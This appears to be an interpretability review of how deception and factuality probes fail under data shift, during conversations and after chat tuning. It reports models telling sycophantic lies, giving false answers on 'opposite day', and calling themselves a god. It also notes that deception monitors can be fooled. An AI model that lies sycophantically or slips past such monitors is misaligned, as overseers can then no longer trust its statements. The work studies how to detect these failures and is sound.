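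Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reports that deception probes can score above 0.96 on clean tests and still be very fragile when the data shift. The tests, on Gemma 3 models, included new domains and eight changes of style. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that one universal probe improved the AUROC by only 0.032, compared with 0.108 when the best probe for each type of deception was chosen in hindsight.

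Natarajan and colleagues also found that the pair of instructions used to train a probe accounted for 70.6% of the variance in probe performance. They conclude that such pairs capture an intent to deceive more than the content of particular lies. This result is about as close as these tests come to finding a direction for intention. Researchers could check the direction against Ward and colleagues' definition by comparing a conversation in which the model has to create a false belief with one in which the user already holds it. If the model intends the false belief, it should have less reason to mislead in the second conversation, and the probe's reading should be lower.

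### Features with labels that are too broad

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that probes built from sparse autoencoder features often generalised worse to shifted data than probes on the full activations of Gemma-2-9B. They trained both kinds of probe on ordinary data and tested them on eight datasets with a shift, such as another language, altered names or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Sparse features might be expected to be more stable, because each is meant to stand for a single concept.

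One feature seemed to represent living rooms. Its AUROC for detecting the phrase "living room" was 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French. Across 16 languages, it responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. The feature had probably meant something like "living room, in English" all along, and the original label was too broad. A new probe trained on French prompts could show whether the model also has the concept in French.

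*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) describes a similar case. The researchers told a model that Ruby eats the tuna and Simon eats the guava, then asked about one of them. The difference between the activations for the Ruby question and the Simon question kept its direction when the names changed, but reversed when the order of the two facts changed. It therefore mainly distinguishes the second person mentioned from the first, rather than Simon from Ruby, and a test that changed only the names would have missed this. The result fits the ordering IDs that Prakash and colleagues found in stories about beliefs.

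### Changes during a conversation

The most striking reversals come from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with each possible answer, and trained a probe to tell from the activations at the answer whether it was factual. They then measured

margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, correct answer) − φ(qᵢ, wrong answer)],

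where φ is the probe's score for an answer to question qᵢ. With invented numbers, scores of 2 for the correct answer and −1 for the wrong one contribute 3 to the margin. If the scores swap, they contribute −3.

In the first test, a user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for false answers. After a few examples, the margin became negative for both the factuality probe and a similar probe of ethical and unethical answers. These probes might have detected only which answer the model was supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained the factuality probe on ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to work on both.

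The new probe still reversed during longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin became negative for questions related to each conversation but stayed positive for general science questions. The percentage of questions the model answered correctly also changed.

| Questions | No earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
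|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The researchers replayed scripts from elsewhere, so Gemma hadn't written its side of these conversations, but a conversation in which Gemma wrote its own replies about consciousness had a similar effect. When two copies of a model argued in a script about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories changed the readings much less. In the chakras conversation, adding a reply in which the model criticised its earlier claims partly restored the margin.

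The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed somewhat weaker reversals than the 27-billion one, and the 4-billion one changed little. Qwen3 14B also showed the opposite-day result, but it answered the harder questions too poorly to be used in the other tests.

The "factual" direction may always have meant "true according to the character now speaking", while the character's views changed. The variable would then have kept its meaning and taken a new value. The swings during the argument fit this explanation, and Lampinen and colleagues also favour an account based on role-play. The findings don't show that "factual" itself changed its meaning. If the whole direction had reversed, the readings for general science questions should have reversed too.

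Alternatively, the model may still represent the ordinary truth about chakras in a direction that the probe missed. Researchers could check by training a new probe on several long conversations and testing it on topics and conversations it hasn't seen. If it identified the correct answers even while the model was giving wrong ones, the original probe would have misread the model. Researchers could then alter the activations along the new direction and see whether the model's answers changed. Lampinen and colleagues couldn't test whether a direction influenced the answers with their main probes, because those probes read the activations only after an answer was already in place.

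They did steer the model along a different direction, taken from the activations before the answer. With an empty prompt, this pushed the model towards "yes". The effect was similar after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakras conversation the same intervention pushed the model towards "no". The effect of a fixed intervention can therefore reverse when the preceding conversation changes, but this doesn't show that the factuality direction controls the answers.

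*Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) comes closer to distinguishing a direction that has moved from a faulty reading. It trains a new classifier for agreement at each turn of a conversation. The classifiers' directions shifted systematically and became more similar as the conversation progressed. However, some turns may have had as few as five examples of agreement or disagreement, and the paper compared the directions using ordinary angles. Testing each classifier on the other turns would show whether the shift affects the readings.

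### Before and after further training

Further training changes the network, so a variable can move or disappear even if the text stays the same. Ying and colleagues compared base models with the chat versions tuned from them. They trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truths and tested them on sycophantic lies. The probes' AUROC was 0.74 for both the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama base models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 for the respective chat versions.

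They infer that further training moves sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood. This is plausible, and Qwen models showed a similar pattern. But the probe trained on everything still worked in the 70-billion-parameter chat model, so the information hadn't disappeared. Some supposed lies may also have been honest changes of mind, which a truth probe should not flag, because a model can reasonably give weight to a user who claims a doctorate in the subject.

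The comparison also doesn't show whether any one direction kept its meaning, because Ying and colleagues trained separate probes for each model. A more direct test would apply the base model's probe to the chat model without retraining it, and compare it on the same statements with a new probe trained on the chat model. If only the new probe worked, the chat model would represent the variable along a different direction. If neither worked, the chat model would have lost the variable or begun to represent it nonlinearly. If the base model's probe still worked, swapping the activations it reads between true and false statements in both models would show whether they still use the variable in the same way.
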